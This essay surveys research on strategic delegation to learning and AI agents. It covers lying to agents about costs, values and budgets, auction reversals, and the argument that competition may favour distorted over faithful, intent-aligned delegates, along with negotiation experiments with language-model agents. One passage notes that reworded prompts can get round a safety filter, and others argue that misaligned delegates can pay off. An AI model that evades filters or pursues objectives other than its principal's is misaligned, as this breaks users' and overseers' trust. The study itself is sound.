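| | Rival plays left | Rival plays right |
|---|---|---|
| **You play top** | 1, 3 | 3, 4 |
| **You play bottom** | 2, 2 | 4, 1 |

Bottom is better for you than top whatever your rival does, so top is dominated. If you tell your agent the truth, it learns to play bottom, the rival's agent learns to respond with left, and you get 2.

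Now suppose you tell your agent that the top-left outcome is worth 5 to you instead of 1. It will prefer top when the rival's agent plays left, and bottom when the rival's agent plays right. The rival's agent prefers right against top and left against bottom, so the two keep cycling through the four outcomes. Over time, your agent plays top half the time and the rival's agent plays left a quarter of the time. By your true preferences, you average 3. If you claim that top-left is worth even more, the rival's agent plays left even less often, and your average approaches 3.5.

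Your rival can lie too. If you have made an extreme claim, his best response is to say that top-left is worth almost 4 to him instead of 3. Your agent then plays top nearly all the time and his plays right, which gives you about 3 and him about 4. You both do better than if you had both told the truth.

The general result applies to any game in which one player has an option that is best whatever the other does. If that player would get more by committing to a different option and letting the rival respond (the Stackelberg outcome), he gains by lying to his agent, provided that the agent accepts a wide enough range of reports. In the proof, he tells his agent that the option he wants to commit to is always best for him. The agent learns to play only that option, and the rival's agent learns the best response to it.

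Katz argued that a rival can't react to a contract he hasn't seen. The rival's agent doesn't see your report either, but it sees what your agent does each round and adapts. For a false report to help you, the game has to last long enough for this to happen. Kolumbus and Nisan's simulations run for 50,000 rounds, which is realistic for online advertising but not for the sale of a house. You also need to know enough about your rival to predict how his agent will adapt, or to find out by trying different reports.

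### The owners' dilemma without visible contracts

When two firms use learning agents to choose how much to produce, an owner who understates her costs to her agent gets the same result as one who visibly pays her manager for sales. She earns 1/32 if only she lies, compared with 1/36 if both owners are truthful, but each owner earns 1/50 if both lie. Kolumbus and Nisan can use these figures because, in this game, the average play of any regret-minimising agents converges to the Nash equilibrium for the costs the owners report.

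The owners' dilemma therefore doesn't need published contracts, and it persists even if owners can change their reports. Once the rival's agent has learned to produce less, an owner who lied could correct her report and earn more for a while, just as she could by privately rewriting a published contract. But the rival's agent would respond to her smaller output by gradually expanding again, until she earned only what she would have earned by reporting honestly from the start. If she expects to stay in the market for long, she does better to keep lying. She might do better still by switching back and forth faster than the rival's agent adapts, but users in Kolumbus and Nisan's model choose a report only once.

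An owner with much lower costs can drive her rival out of the market by understating her cost. Suppose demand is the same as before, and each unit costs 0.3 for firm 1 to produce and 0.6 for firm 2. If both tell the truth, firm 2 sells a little and earns 0.001, while firm 1 earns 0.111. In the equilibrium of the reporting game, firm 1 reports a cost of 0.2. Its agent then produces so much that firm 2's agent learns to produce nothing, and firm 1 earns 0.120. The price falls from 0.63 to 0.60 even though only one firm is left. Truthful reports are an equilibrium only if at least one firm would produce nothing anyway, or if both firms have no production costs and so can't understate them, because the model doesn't allow reports below zero.

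In other games, both players lie but get the same payoffs as if both had told the truth. Kolumbus and Nisan consider games in which one player wants to match the other's choice and the other wants to avoid a match, like a goalkeeper and a penalty taker. In their example, truthful reports give the players 0.20 and 0.33. If only the first player lies, he can get 0.33, and if only the second lies, she can get 0.40. In equilibrium both lie, and they get 0.20 and 0.33 again. The same holds for every game of this type with two options for each player.

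Each of these games has a single outcome at which regret-minimising agents can settle, but Chicken has more than one. Kolumbus and Nisan prove that in any game with more than one such outcome, some regret-minimising agents never settle, even on average, so the result of honest reports depends on the learning algorithms. A lie can remove that uncertainty. If a driver tells her agent that a crash is worth 2, going straight becomes its best option whatever the other driver does, and a rival's agent that learns from play will learn to swerve.

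### How learning agents reverse the rules of auctions

In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. Economists like this format because it makes honesty simple. Your bid decides whether you win but not what you pay, so you can do no better than to bid what the item is worth to you. In a first-price auction, the winner pays their own bid, so everyone has a reason to bid less than the item is worth to them.

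The companion paper, *Auctions between Regret-Minimizing Agents* (Kolumbus and Nisan, 2021), finds that this advice reverses when learning agents bid. Suppose an item is worth 0.4 to you and 0.5 to your rival, and your agents bid for such items repeatedly in second-price auctions. If you both report honestly, your rival's agent always wins and you get nothing. If you report a value of 1 instead, your agent always wins after a short learning phase and pays about 0.27 on average, so you gain about 0.13 per auction.

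The price is low because of how the losing agent learns. Any bid it can make, from 0 up to its reported value of 0.5, loses and earns nothing, so it has no reason to prefer bidding 0.5 to bidding 0.1 and keeps spreading its bids over the whole range. *Games with Payments between Learning Agents* (2024) describes this as a degree of tacit collusion, because the seller earns less than she would from truthful bids.

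Your lie helps you only if your rival's report stays below a limit a little less than twice your true value. If he reported 0.9, your agent would pay at least 0.45 on average for something worth 0.4 to you, and you would do better to let him win. Kolumbus and Nisan find many equilibria in which one user exaggerates as much as possible and the other reports something below this limit. They see no natural way to choose among these equilibria, so they can't predict how much the seller would earn.

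In a first-price auction, the agents learn to bid less than their users' values without being lied to. Suppose two agents each use an algorithm that rarely picks options that have done badly so far, and their bidding settles down. Kolumbus and Nisan prove that the agent with the higher reported value then wins almost every time and pays about the lower reported value. This is what would happen if the users bid their reported values in a second-price auction, so honest reports are best. Kolumbus and Nisan suspect that the same holds even if the bidding doesn't settle, at least with multiplicative weights, but they haven't proved it.

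The result covers only a single item. When a website sells two advertising slots at once, honest reporting is no longer the best strategy. Kolumbus and Nisan simulate a first-price auction in which the top slot gets twice as many clicks as the bottom one, and a click is worth 1 to each of two advertisers. If both report honestly, each earns 0.52. In equilibrium, one claims a very high value and earns about 0.83, while the other reports 0.54 and earns about 0.50. As in the game of Chicken, each would rather be the one who exaggerates, but if both do, both lose money. The seller's share of the total value falls from 31% with honest reports to 11% in equilibrium.

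### Automated bidding for advertisements

Many advertisers already use such agents. They give an autobidder a budget or a target cost per sale, and it bids to show their advertisement alongside individual searches. Kolumbus and Nisan's assumption that agents learn by minimising regret is plausible, because two studies they cite found bids consistent with it in large sets of advertising data.

Alimohammadi, Mehta and Perlroth (2023), in *Incentive Compatibility in the Auto-bidding World*, ask whether advertisers should be honest with their autobidders. They assume that an advertiser wants the most valuable set of searches that her budget or target allows, and that all the autobidders quickly adjust when one advertiser changes her report. In their example, two advertisers compete for four searches in second-price auctions:

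| | Search 1 | Search 2 | Search 3 | Search 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value to advertiser 1 | 2.1 | 40 | 30 | 20 |
| Value to advertiser 2 | 1 | 20 | 25 | 100 |

Each autobidder multiplies its advertiser's values by a single factor to get its bids. Advertiser 1 has a budget of 20 and advertiser 2 has a budget of 49. If both report honestly, there is an equilibrium in which advertiser 1 wins the first two searches, worth 42.1 to her, and spends about 19. If she reports a budget of only 10, she wins the first three, worth 72.1, and spends 10.

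Reporting a smaller budget can win an advertiser more searches because her losing bids set the price that her rival pays. In the first equilibrium, advertiser 1's autobidder bids 70% of her values, so advertiser 2 can afford searches 3 and 4 for 35. In the second, it bids her full values, so the same two searches would cost him 50, just over his budget. He therefore buys only search 4, and his autobidder lowers its bids on the rest. Honest reporting could also win advertiser 1 three searches, but it might win her only two, whereas reporting a budget of 10 guarantees her three.

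Alimohammadi and colleagues prove that advertisers sometimes gain by misreporting a budget or a target in both first-price and second-price auctions. In first-price auctions, reporting truthfully is always best if the autobidders have to use a single factor for all their bids. But using a single factor isn't the best way to bid in a first-price auction, so advertisers might try to avoid the restriction, for example by splitting one campaign into several. With two advertisers, reporting truthfully is also safer when both value much the same searches.

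Li and Tang (2022) numerically approximated how autobidders would behave and found examples in which advertisers gained by misreporting. Like Kolumbus and Nisan's results, theirs show that the incentive exists, but not that advertisers act on it.

### When a limit on the agent makes honesty costly

*When Is Delegated Play Truthful?* (Dube, 2026), a preprint from July, gives a rule for when to be honest with your agent. Each report you could give the agent leads it to take some action, so choosing a report means choosing one of those actions. The most you can gain by lying is how much better for you the best of those actions is than the one an honest report produces. Dube calls this difference the agent's within-range regret. If it is zero, you have no reason to lie, and Dube calls the agent loyal.

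The rule follows almost directly from the definitions, but it has a less obvious consequence for limits on agents, such as bid caps. Dube proves that a limit on an agent's output can't do all of the following:

- stop an honest report from producing the user's best action;
- keep honesty the user's best policy;
- leave her best action available through some other report.

If the best action is still available and honest reporting is still optimal, an honest report must produce that action, so the limit hasn't affected her. This assumes that there is only one best action.

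Dube tested this on 25 language models from five providers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. Each model bid for a client in a first-price auction against one competitor, whose bid was equally likely to be anything from 0 to 300. The client's best bid is half of what the item is worth to him. The prompt told the model to maximise the client's expected gain. Dube then applied a cap the model didn't know about, which left bids up to 40 unchanged and reduced higher bids to 40 plus two fifths of the excess.

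Suppose the item is worth 200. If the client reports this honestly, a model that bids sensibly offers 100, the cap cuts the bid to 64, and the client earns 29.0 on average. If he claims the item is worth 375, the model bids 188, the cap cuts the bid to about 99, and he earns 33.3. Lying increased the client's earnings with every model. Seventeen models bid half the reported value, up to the maximum of 300, at every report. With these models, the best lie was 1.76 times the true value on average and earned the client an extra 5.79, about 15% of what he would earn with the best possible bids. With the other models, the average extra earnings ranged from 2.24 to 5.77.

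The test reveals little about how the models differ, because any agent that bids half the reported value under this cap will produce the same 5.79. The lower figures mostly come from smaller models that bid less precisely, so they don't mean that honesty serves those models' users better. Dube chose the cap himself and looked for the best lie by trying 25 reports with each model. The experiment shows that users gain by exaggerating when their agent bids sensibly under this kind of cap. It doesn't show that any real agent has such a cap or that users would find the best lie.

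Dube varied the limit to see what would bring honesty back:

- A hard cap of 40 made honesty the best policy with all 25 models, because no report could get a higher bid through. But it cost clients 16.2 on average compared with the best possible bids.
- Letting the model choose from four allowed bids, one of which was half the reported value, made honesty the best policy with four of the five models he tested. GPT-4o chose three quarters of the value instead, so its client would have gained by understating.
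- Telling the model the formula for the cap worked well with Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5. The other three got the arithmetic wrong, and the gain from lying rose from about 5.8 to between 9.0 and 14.1.

Dube draws a parallel with safety measures for language models. If a filter changes a model's answer but a reworded prompt would still get the original answer, users have a reason to reword their prompts. He hasn't measured this with the models' own refusals, and he lists it as an open problem.

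### Two different reasons to lie

Dube's client lies because the cap stops his agent from doing what he wants, and lying makes the agent act more like a faithful delegate. He would accept an agent without the cap and tell it the truth. Kolumbus and Nisan's users lie to make a faithful delegate act differently from how the users themselves would. The owner who understates her costs would refuse an agent that saw through her lie.

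The difference comes from what each model assumes about rivals. Dube measures the gain from lying while holding the other agents' behaviour fixed, so a loyal agent always deserves the truth. In Kolumbus and Nisan's model the other agents adapt, so a user may gain by misinforming an agent that already makes the best response to what its rival does. The auction results show how much this matters:

| | Second-price auction | First-price auction |
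|---|---|---|
| **Dube: the agent bids the value you report, and the rival's bids are fixed** | Be honest | Understate |
| **Kolumbus and Nisan: both agents learn** | Exaggerating can pay | Be honest |

Dube claims that his rule generalises Kolumbus and Nisan's reversal. The example with items worth 0.4 to you and 0.5 to your rival tests this claim. When you report honestly, the rival's agent learns to bid more than 0.4. Your agent can then win only by paying more than the item is worth to you, so losing is its best option and its within-range regret is zero. If the rival's behaviour is fixed, Dube's rule implies that you can't gain by lying. But in Kolumbus and Nisan's simulation, you gain about 0.13 per auction by lying, because the rival's agent bids less once it keeps losing.

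The result is the same in the quantity game. With honest reports, each firm's agent already makes its best response to the other's output, so Dube's rule gives no reason to lie. Yet an owner gains by lying, because the rival's agent then reduces its output.

Dube's rule can cover these cases if an "action" means the agent's entire way of learning and bidding, including how rivals will adapt to it. The rule is then true but amounts to little more than that you should lie if another report would serve you better. An agent that always made the best response to its rival would also no longer count as loyal, since a different way of playing would have earned its user more.

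Another of Dube's examples shows the danger of judging a limit while holding rivals' choices fixed. Two users each choose between a safe option that yields 3 and a joint project that yields 4 for each of them if both choose it and nothing for a user who chooses it alone. Against a rival who is equally likely to choose either, the safe option is better, so a limit that rules out the joint project seems harmless, but it also prevents both users from getting 4. Dube leaves open what happens to prices and payoffs when every user exaggerates to get around a cap.

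Whether you should tell your agent the truth therefore depends on whether it does the best it can for you against its rivals as they are, and whether those rivals adapt to it. If it does its best and the rivals don't adapt, as in a single purchase from a shop with fixed prices, lying can only hurt you. When rivals do adapt, lying can also make up for a lack of foresight in the agent. An agent that took account of how its rival would learn could choose to overproduce without its owner lying about her costs. Dube's test can't show whether language models have that foresight, because the competitor's bids never responded to the models' bids.

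## Is a faithful AI agent a losing choice when rivals can choose theirs?

Intent alignment asks an AI agent to try to do what its principal wants. If strategic delegation pays, principals who compete with each other may prefer agents that pursue something else. The argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Principals will compete with each other through AI delegates.
2. Each principal can set her delegate's objective.
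3. Rival delegates respond to how her delegate behaves.
4. Some distorted objective improves the rivals' responses by more than it costs her in worse choices by her own delegate.
5. Therefore each principal does better with a distorted delegate, and competition will drive out faithful ones.

The first two premises already hold in markets such as online advertising, and whether rivals respond varies by case. Economists have studied the fourth premise most, and it is true surprisingly often. But the conclusion doesn't follow from the premises as they stand, because an objective that does better than the faithful one against some rivals may do worse against others.

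### Why a small distortion is nearly free

A faithful delegate already makes the best response to its rival, so a small change in its action barely lowers the principal's payoff. Even a small change in the rival's action, though, can affect her noticeably, because the rival didn't choose it to maximize her payoff.

We can calculate both effects in the quantity game, where, as before, the price is 1 minus total output and each unit costs 1/2. Suppose owner 1 understates her cost to her delegate by e. Her output rises by 2e/3 and her rival's falls by e/3. If the rival's output had stayed the same, her profit would have fallen by 4e²/9. The rival's lower output raises the price on everything she sells, which adds e/18 + 2e²/9 to her profit. The table gives these amounts in thousandths. On that scale, her profit is 27.8 when both delegates are faithful.

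| Understatement of cost | Loss from her own extra output | Gain from the rival's cut | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 0.4 | 1.9 | 1.5 |
| 0.06 | 1.6 | 4.1 | 2.5 |
| 0.125 | 6.9 | 10.4 | 3.5 |
| 0.25 | 27.8 | 27.8 | 0 |

Halving the distortion e from 0.06 to 0.03 cuts the loss to a quarter but the gain only to a little under half. The gain is roughly proportional to e, while the loss is proportional to e², which is much smaller when e is small. By this first-order argument, a small enough distortion in the right direction must produce a net gain.

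### How many games this covers

Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel (2007), in *What to maximize if you must*, turned this reasoning into a general theorem while addressing a different question. The economists Armen Alchian and Milton Friedman had argued that competition eliminates firms that don't maximise profit, so economists can assume that the survivors do. Heifetz and colleagues modelled large populations of players whose objectives are their true payoffs plus a positive, negative or zero bias, such as a weight on the rival's payoff. Players with higher true payoffs become more common over time.

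They prove that in almost every game, and for almost every kind of bias, a player facing an unbiased rival gets a higher true payoff with some amount of the bias than with none. Competition therefore doesn't produce a population of unbiased players. They also point out that in almost every strategic interaction, a player benefits from hiring a delegate whose preferences differ from the player's own.

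"Almost every" here means that a game and a bias drawn at random from a broad family would have zero probability of being an exception. But the games people face aren't drawn at random, and zero-sum games are among the exceptions.

The theorem also covers only players who choose from a continuous range, such as prices or quantities, and settle on a choice that isn't at the edge of the range. If a delegate chooses between two options and clearly prefers one, a slight distortion won't change what it does. Even where the theorem applies, not every bias helps. If a little concern for the rival's payoff helps a player, a little spite usually hurts, so a principal who misjudges how her rival responds can distort her delegate's objective in the wrong direction and end up worse off.

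Heifetz and colleagues mostly assume that players can see each other's preferences. They relax this in an example where each player's payoff is

(α − b × rival's action − own action) × own action,

and a biased player overestimates or underestimates α, the return to her own action. Each player sees the other's bias with some random error, which can't exceed a fixed size. If the initial biases lie within a wide enough range, the population settles on a bias of

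b²α / (4 + 2b − b²).

In the quantity game, the highest price buyers will pay exceeds the unit cost by α = 1/2. As b approaches 1 and the two products become identical, the bias approaches 0.1, which matches the equilibrium where both owners report a cost of 2/5 instead of 1/2. When b is 0.5, each firm's output has half as much effect on the other's price, and the bias is only 0.026. The incentive to distort therefore shrinks quickly as rivals affect each other less.

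*The dynamic evolution of preferences* (Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel, 2007) gives general conditions that determine which preferences prevail in the long run, and applies them to overconfidence. In other models, unbiased players survive when nobody can observe preferences at all, which agrees with Katz's argument about secret contracts.

### Three claims that are easy to confuse

People who say that faithful delegates lose might mean any of these:

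- A faithful delegate is not the best response to another faithful delegate.
- A faithful delegate is never the best response, whatever delegate the rival sends.
- A faithful delegate is dominated, because one particular distorted delegate does better whatever the rival sends.

Heifetz and colleagues' theorem supports only the weakest of these claims, because it applies to a rival with no bias. In Chicken, for example, a faithful delegate was the best response to a distorted one, so competition wouldn't eliminate faithful delegates.

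Quantity competition comes much closer to the strongest claim. By the earlier formula, if the rival reports a cost of x to its delegate, owner 1's best report is

(2 − x) / 4.

This equals her true cost of 1/2 only if x is 0, in which case the rival's delegate produces so much that she does best to produce nothing. For any positive x, some distorted report beats the truth as long as both firms produce. The truth is also best if the rival reports 3/4 or more, because its delegate then stays out of the market and she has a monopoly.

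To show that the truth is dominated, we need one report that beats it every time. If both firms produce, the truth earns owner 1 x²/9, and a report of 2/5 earns her

(x² + x/10 − 1/50) / 9.

The second figure is larger whenever x is above 1/5. The table gives her profit in thousandths.

| Rival's report | Truth | Report of 2/5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| 0.375 | 15.6 | 17.6 |
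| 0.4 | 17.8 | 20.0 |
| 0.5 | 27.8 | 31.1 |

Reporting a cost of 2/5 earns more than reporting the truth when the rival's report x is above 1/5 and at most 1/2, but earns less if the rival reports 1/10. More generally, understating the cost by e beats the truth only if the rival's report is above 2e, so a rival that reports a low enough cost can make any given distortion worse than the truth.

A sensible rival wouldn't be that aggressive. If owner 1 doesn't overstate her cost, a rival with the same true cost always earns more by reporting 3/8 than by reporting anything lower. Once she can rule out reports below 3/8, reporting her true cost is dominated. The strongest claim therefore holds in this game only if she can trust her rival to act in its own interest.

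A faithful delegate can be a dominated choice and still reduce its owner's profit only slightly, though the loss depends on the market. Suppose an owner insists on a faithful delegate and her rival knows it. The rival reports 3/8, and she earns 0.0156, which is 22% less than the 0.0200 she would earn if both distorted. In the earlier example of firms that compete on price, an owner who stays faithful while her rival softens its manager earns 0.259, compared with 0.260 if both distorted and 0.250 if neither did. A distorted delegate would earn more in both markets, but when firms compete on price, a user who valued an honest relationship with her agent might well give up less than half a percent of her profit to keep it.

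### When a faithful delegate is the best choice

Distorting an agent's objective can't help its user if the rival's choice doesn't depend on what the agent does. In that case, by Dube's rule, a user whose agent already makes the best response has no reason to lie to it.

This also covers rivals that could respond but have no reason to. Kolumbus and Nisan point out that if one side's agent has an option that is best whatever the other agent does, it will learn to play that option. The other user then can't do better than an agent that plays the best response to it. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, both agents have such an option, which is to cheat. A rival's faithful delegate will cheat whatever yours does, so your best delegate also cheats, and two faithful delegates are an equilibrium. This is bad for both of you, but neither of you can escape it alone by changing how your own delegate values the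 outcomes.

The other exception is strict opposition, where whatever one principal gains, the other loses. If such a game has a finite number of options, it has a value v. The first principal can guarantee herself an average of at least v by choosing her options with the right probabilities, and the second can likewise hold her to an average of at most v. Now suppose the second principal sends a faithful delegate and the first sends any distorted one.

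1. In equilibrium, the faithful delegate makes the best response to the distorted one, judged by its principal's true preferences.
2. This response is at least as good for its principal as the probabilities that would hold the first principal to v.
3. So the first principal gets at most v.
4. With a faithful delegate, she would have got exactly v.

No distortion therefore helps against a faithful opponent. The same holds for agents that learn by minimising regret, because over many rounds they do about as well as any fixed set of probabilities would have. This agrees with Kolumbus and Nisan's results. Users could sometimes gain by lying in their games resembling penalty kicks, but their condition for honesty to be stable always holds when the two players' payoffs add up to a constant.

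The first-order argument fails here because the rival's action is already his best one. A small change in it barely lowers his payoff, and since your gain is exactly his loss, it barely raises yours.

Distorting a delegate's objective in such a game can even hurt the player who does it. Suppose two players each show heads or tails. The matcher wins 1 from the other if the coins match and loses 1 if they don't. With faithful delegates, each side shows heads half the time and both average 0. If the other player tells his delegate that winning with tails against heads is worth 3 instead of 1, the matcher's faithful delegate shows heads only a third of the time, but both still average 0. The matcher can then exploit this distortion by telling her own delegate that matching on heads is worth 7. His delegate then shows heads only a fifth of the time, and she wins 0.2 per round on average.

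Few real conflicts are purely zero-sum. Rival firms would both like higher prices, and negotiators on both sides lose if the talks fail. Delegates with distorted objectives win concessions in these situations because there is an outcome both sides want to avoid.

Secret objectives also remove the incentive, and so do objectives that the principal can quietly revise, unless learning agents play each other many times.

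### Commitment without a distorted objective

The argument also assumes that a faithful agent can't commit itself. Suppose owner 1's agent could sign a binding public contract to produce 1/4 before the rival chose its output. A faithful agent would sign it, because the rival would then produce only 1/8 and owner 1 would earn 1/32, as much as she could earn by distorting the agent's objective. She would therefore not need to give a false view of her costs to an agent that understood her situation and could bind itself.

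Features of a delegate other than its objective can also influence rivals. *Delegate Pricing to Algorithms* (2026) models firms that choose how fast their pricing algorithms learn but leave the algorithms' payoffs unchanged. Its approach resembles Kolumbus and Nisan's, except that users there changed the agent's objective. A rule requiring every agent to have a faithful objective would therefore still let users pick agents for their effect on rivals.

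This weakens the link between the argument and intent alignment. When a user orders her agent to refuse any offer below 40, the order reflects what she wants at the time. A conflict arises if the other side later offers 30 and she would rather take it. An agent that tries to do what she wants now would accept, while one that tries to do what she wanted when she sent it would refuse. To benefit from commitment, she needs the second kind of agent, whether it refuses because she changed its objective or because it treats her order as binding.

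### What distortion can cost

A principal who distorts her agent's objective is betting on how her rival will respond. If owner 1 understates her cost by 0.125 and the rival doesn't cut its output, she loses a quarter of her profit. This is a realistic risk, because managers in the Berlin experiment often refused to cut output.

Suppose she thinks there is an even chance that the rival will respond, and that otherwise it will keep producing 1/6. Her best understatement falls from 0.125 to about 0.04, and her expected gain falls from 0.0035 to 0.0006, about a sixth as much. The first-order argument still holds, because any chance of a response makes some small distortion worthwhile. But her expected profit rises by only 2%, which might not justify the effort of working out the right distortion.

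The agent may also apply the distortion to decisions it was not meant for. Suppose owner 1 uses the same agent to set her output in a second market of the same size, where she has no competitor. An agent that understates her cost by 0.125 produces too much there and loses her 3.9 thousandths, more than the 3.5 thousandths it gains her in the first market. If she has to use one objective for both markets, her best understatement is about 0.06, which gains her 1.6 thousandths in total.

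Most people don't know in advance what they will ask an AI agent to do. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) argues that a principal should therefore judge a delegate by how well it is likely to do on the problems it will meet. These may differ from the ones she would have faced herself, because a capable agent has access to more options. By this reasoning, a somewhat misaligned agent may still be worth using if it opens up better opportunities, such as deals she would never have had time to pursue.

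A user can avoid much of the harm from reusing an agent with a distorted objective by writing a different prompt for each task. But a rival has little reason to believe in an objective that is so easy to change. An objective built in by training is a firmer commitment, but it is more likely to carry over into other tasks. Users can avoid this trade-off if their agents play many rounds against the same rivals and those rivals learn.

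### What aligned agents achieve together

Sourbut and colleagues look at the same delegates from the principals' collective point of view. They score four things from 0 to 1: how closely each agent's preferences match its principal's, how well each agent pursues its own preferences, how similar the agents' preferences are to each other, and how well the agents cooperate.

They prove that in some games between two agents, each perfectly rational and perfectly aligned with its principal, the only equilibrium loses almost everything the principals could have gained together. If the agents also cooperate perfectly, they reach an outcome that can't be improved for one principal without making another worse off.

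Their main theorem limits how far the principals' average payoff can fall below the best possible. The limit is the sum of terms for misalignment, agents' mistakes and failures to cooperate, plus a remainder that disappears if the scale of an agent's preferences relative to its principal's is the same for every agent. In simulations of small random games, principals did better as alignment, competence and cooperation each rose, and alignment mattered most.

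In the quantity game, an owner who alone distorts her delegate's objective raises her own profit but lowers the two owners' combined profit. That combined profit could be at most 62.5 thousandths. It is 55.6 with faithful delegates that don't cooperate, 46.9 if one owner distorts, and 40.0 if both do.

Sourbut and colleagues take each agent's objective as given, but cooperation between agents can give principals a new reason to change it. Suppose the two delegates in Chicken cooperate perfectly, meaning they choose the outcome with the highest total payoff for the agents. Both swerving gives a total of 6, more than the 5 from one driver going straight, so both swerve and each principal gets 3. Now suppose you triple every payoff in your delegate's objective. Both swerving now gives 9 + 3 = 12, while you going straight and your rival swerving gives 12 + 1 = 13. The delegates choose the second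 outcome, and you get 4 instead of 3.

Although you have exaggerated how strongly you feel, your delegate still ranks every outcome and gamble exactly as you do, so it is perfectly aligned by Sourbut and colleagues' measure. Your rival can triple his numbers too, which brings you both back to 3 and gives each of you a reason to exaggerate further.

Delegates that used the Nash bargaining solution would avoid this problem. They would choose the outcome with the largest product of the two sides' gains over a crash, rather than the largest sum, so a principal who tripled her numbers would triple every product and leave the choice unchanged. But she could still gain by raising the payoff at which her delegate would walk away, as in the example of splitting 100.

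## Do people distort the instructions of AI agents, and does it work?

For a distorted objective to benefit a user, she must choose one, her agent must act on it, and the other side must give way. Experiments with AI negotiators have tested parts of this process, usually against another AI agent. None of the experiments described here tests whether two people who can both choose their agents' objectives will choose the distorted ones that the theory predicts.

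### What people tell their agents

Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing AI Negotiations*, describe a competition in which 253 people wrote prompts for AI negotiators. Every agent ran on GPT-4o-mini, which had followed prompts more faithfully than other OpenAI models in pilot tests. The agents bargained with each other about 120,000 times, over the price of a chair, the terms of a lease and a job offer.

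According to MIT Sloan, many entrants assumed that a ruthless agent would do best. So people do choose tough agents, but that doesn't mean they distort the agents' objectives. A seller who wants as much money as possible and tells her agent to be ruthless is giving it her true objective. She distorts that objective if she tells the agent to reject prices she would accept herself. Vaccaro and colleagues scored the prompts for warmth and dominance, which doesn't separate honest instructions from distorted ones. They also judged agents on the total value of their deals, the impression they left and their speed, so entrants had reasons to make their agents less ruthless that a real seller might not have.

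In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), Claude, the company's AI model, interviewed 69 employees about which of their belongings they wanted to sell, what they wanted to buy, and how their agents should bargain. Claude agents then did all the trading. One employee told the agent to negotiate hard and start with low offers. Another wanted to be thought of as nice and not as a haggler. A gentle agent represented that person faithfully, because they cared about more than getting a good price.

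A prompt can also accidentally differ from what its author wants. Imas, Lee and Misra (2025) found in *Agentic Interactions* that the prompt writers' gender and personality explained a substantial part of the difference in outcomes, although the agents had no access to that information. People also differed in what the paper calls machine fluency, the ability to get an agent to pursue one's objective. In notes from a talk on the project, where agents buy and sell cars, prompts with strict limits, such as a minimum price, count as bad. But a strict limit is also the simplest way to commit an agent, so a researcher can't tell a clumsy prompt from a strategic one without knowing what its author intended.

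People don't always want to give an AI agent control. In *Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026), 243 people traded coloured chips in groups of three, with access to a different kind of AI help in each game. An advisor suggested offers, a coach commented on the player's own offers, and a delegate traded for the player. All three used the same model. Of the participants, 44% preferred the advisor and 19% the delegate, although only access to the delegate significantly increased what the groups earned. With an advisor or a coach, people often changed or ignored the AI's suggestions. The participants couldn't choose the delegate's objective, so the experiment didn't test distortion. But committing through an agent requires giving up control, which most of the participants preferred to keep.

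### Strategy or moral distance

Someone might give an agent harsher instructions than she would carry out in person because she feels less responsible for what a machine does. This motive, called moral distance, doesn't involve influencing a rival.

An experiment could separate the motives by having the agent divide money with a person who must accept its decision. A strategic principal would gain nothing from distorting the agent's objective, because the other person cannot respond. Someone who wanted distance from an unkind decision would still give the harsher instructions. None of the four studies above makes this comparison.

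Delegating to agents can also increase cooperation in a collective-risk dilemma, the kind of game Milinski and colleagues used, according to a 2021 study by Domingos and colleagues that Zhu and colleagues cite. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (Han, Leibo and colleagues, 2026) lists as an open question whether delegating to AI makes people more or less cooperative and honest. Answering this wouldn't show whether people use AI agents to commit themselves. An agent harsher than its user might reflect either motive, and a kinder one could also be strategic, as with the softer managers of firms that compete on price.

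### Whether tough agents get better deals

In the competition, agents with warmer prompts reached agreement significantly more often. They also earned more points overall in the lease and job negotiations, which covered several issues. In talks that ended in a deal, though, warm agents earned less and dominant agents claimed more. The splitting example had the same trade-off, and a principal who didn't know her rival's d did best by accepting some risk of failure. Failure seems to have been more harmful in the competition, since Vaccaro told MIT Sloan that cold or ruthless agents tended to do worse.

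This isn't strong evidence against commitment, because an agent can be friendly while refusing to go below 40. Vaccaro and colleagues measured warmth and dominance separately for this sort of reason. The prompts being compared were also written by different people, and those who wrote warm prompts may have written better ones in other ways.

Anthropic found that aggressive instructions had no statistically significant effect on whether an item sold or on what a buyer paid. Items from aggressive sellers went for about $6 more, but those sellers had named asking prices about $26 higher in their interviews. Once Anthropic accounted for the higher asking prices, the $6 difference was no longer statistically significant.

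That adjustment makes sense if the aggressive sellers had better things to sell. But if they asked for more than they expected to get, the inflated price was part of their tough instructions, and the $6 may be what those instructions earned them. We can't tell from the comparison which explanation is right. The market was also friendly, with 69 colleagues and more than 500 items, and a buyer who met a stubborn seller could look at something else.

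The choice of model made a clearer difference. In two of four parallel copies of the market, Anthropic randomly assigned people either Claude Opus 4.5 or the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. For the same item, sellers using Opus got $2.68 more on average than those using Haiku, and buyers using Opus paid $2.45 less, in a market where the median price was $12. Yet participants rated the two models' deals as equally fair, so users may not learn from experience which agent or instructions serve them best.

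A company could also get a tougher agent by switching provider. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) had nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba conduct 9,840 supply contract negotiations. When each model bargained with a copy of itself, the buyer got on average 40% of the gains with OpenAI's models, 50% with Google's and 70% with Alibaba's Qwen models. When the companies' best models faced each other, Google's Gemini 3 Pro got 67% of the gains as a buyer, while Qwen3-Max got only 27% as a seller.

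Qwen3-Max created almost as much total value as its competitors, so it was not a weak model, but it gave more of that value away. A company that chooses a provider because its model bargains hard is delegating strategically, even if it puts nothing false in the prompt.

### Misstating your patience

Liang and Xu also tested something close to a distorted objective. In their negotiations, a seller makes goods for 30 a unit and a buyer resells them for 60. Only the buyer knows whether demand is high or low. For up to ten rounds, the two sides take turns proposing a quantity and a payment, and they get nothing if they don't agree.

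Each agent's prompt states how patient both sides are. A patience of 0.9 means a deal one round later is worth 90% as much. In Ariel Rubinstein's standard model of alternating offers, the more patient side gets more because it loses less by waiting. If neither side has private information and both have a patience of 0.9, whoever offers first gets 53% of the gains. If that side's patience is 0.7 instead, it gets 27%. A principal with a true patience of 0.7 therefore has good reason to tell her agent that her patience is 0.9.

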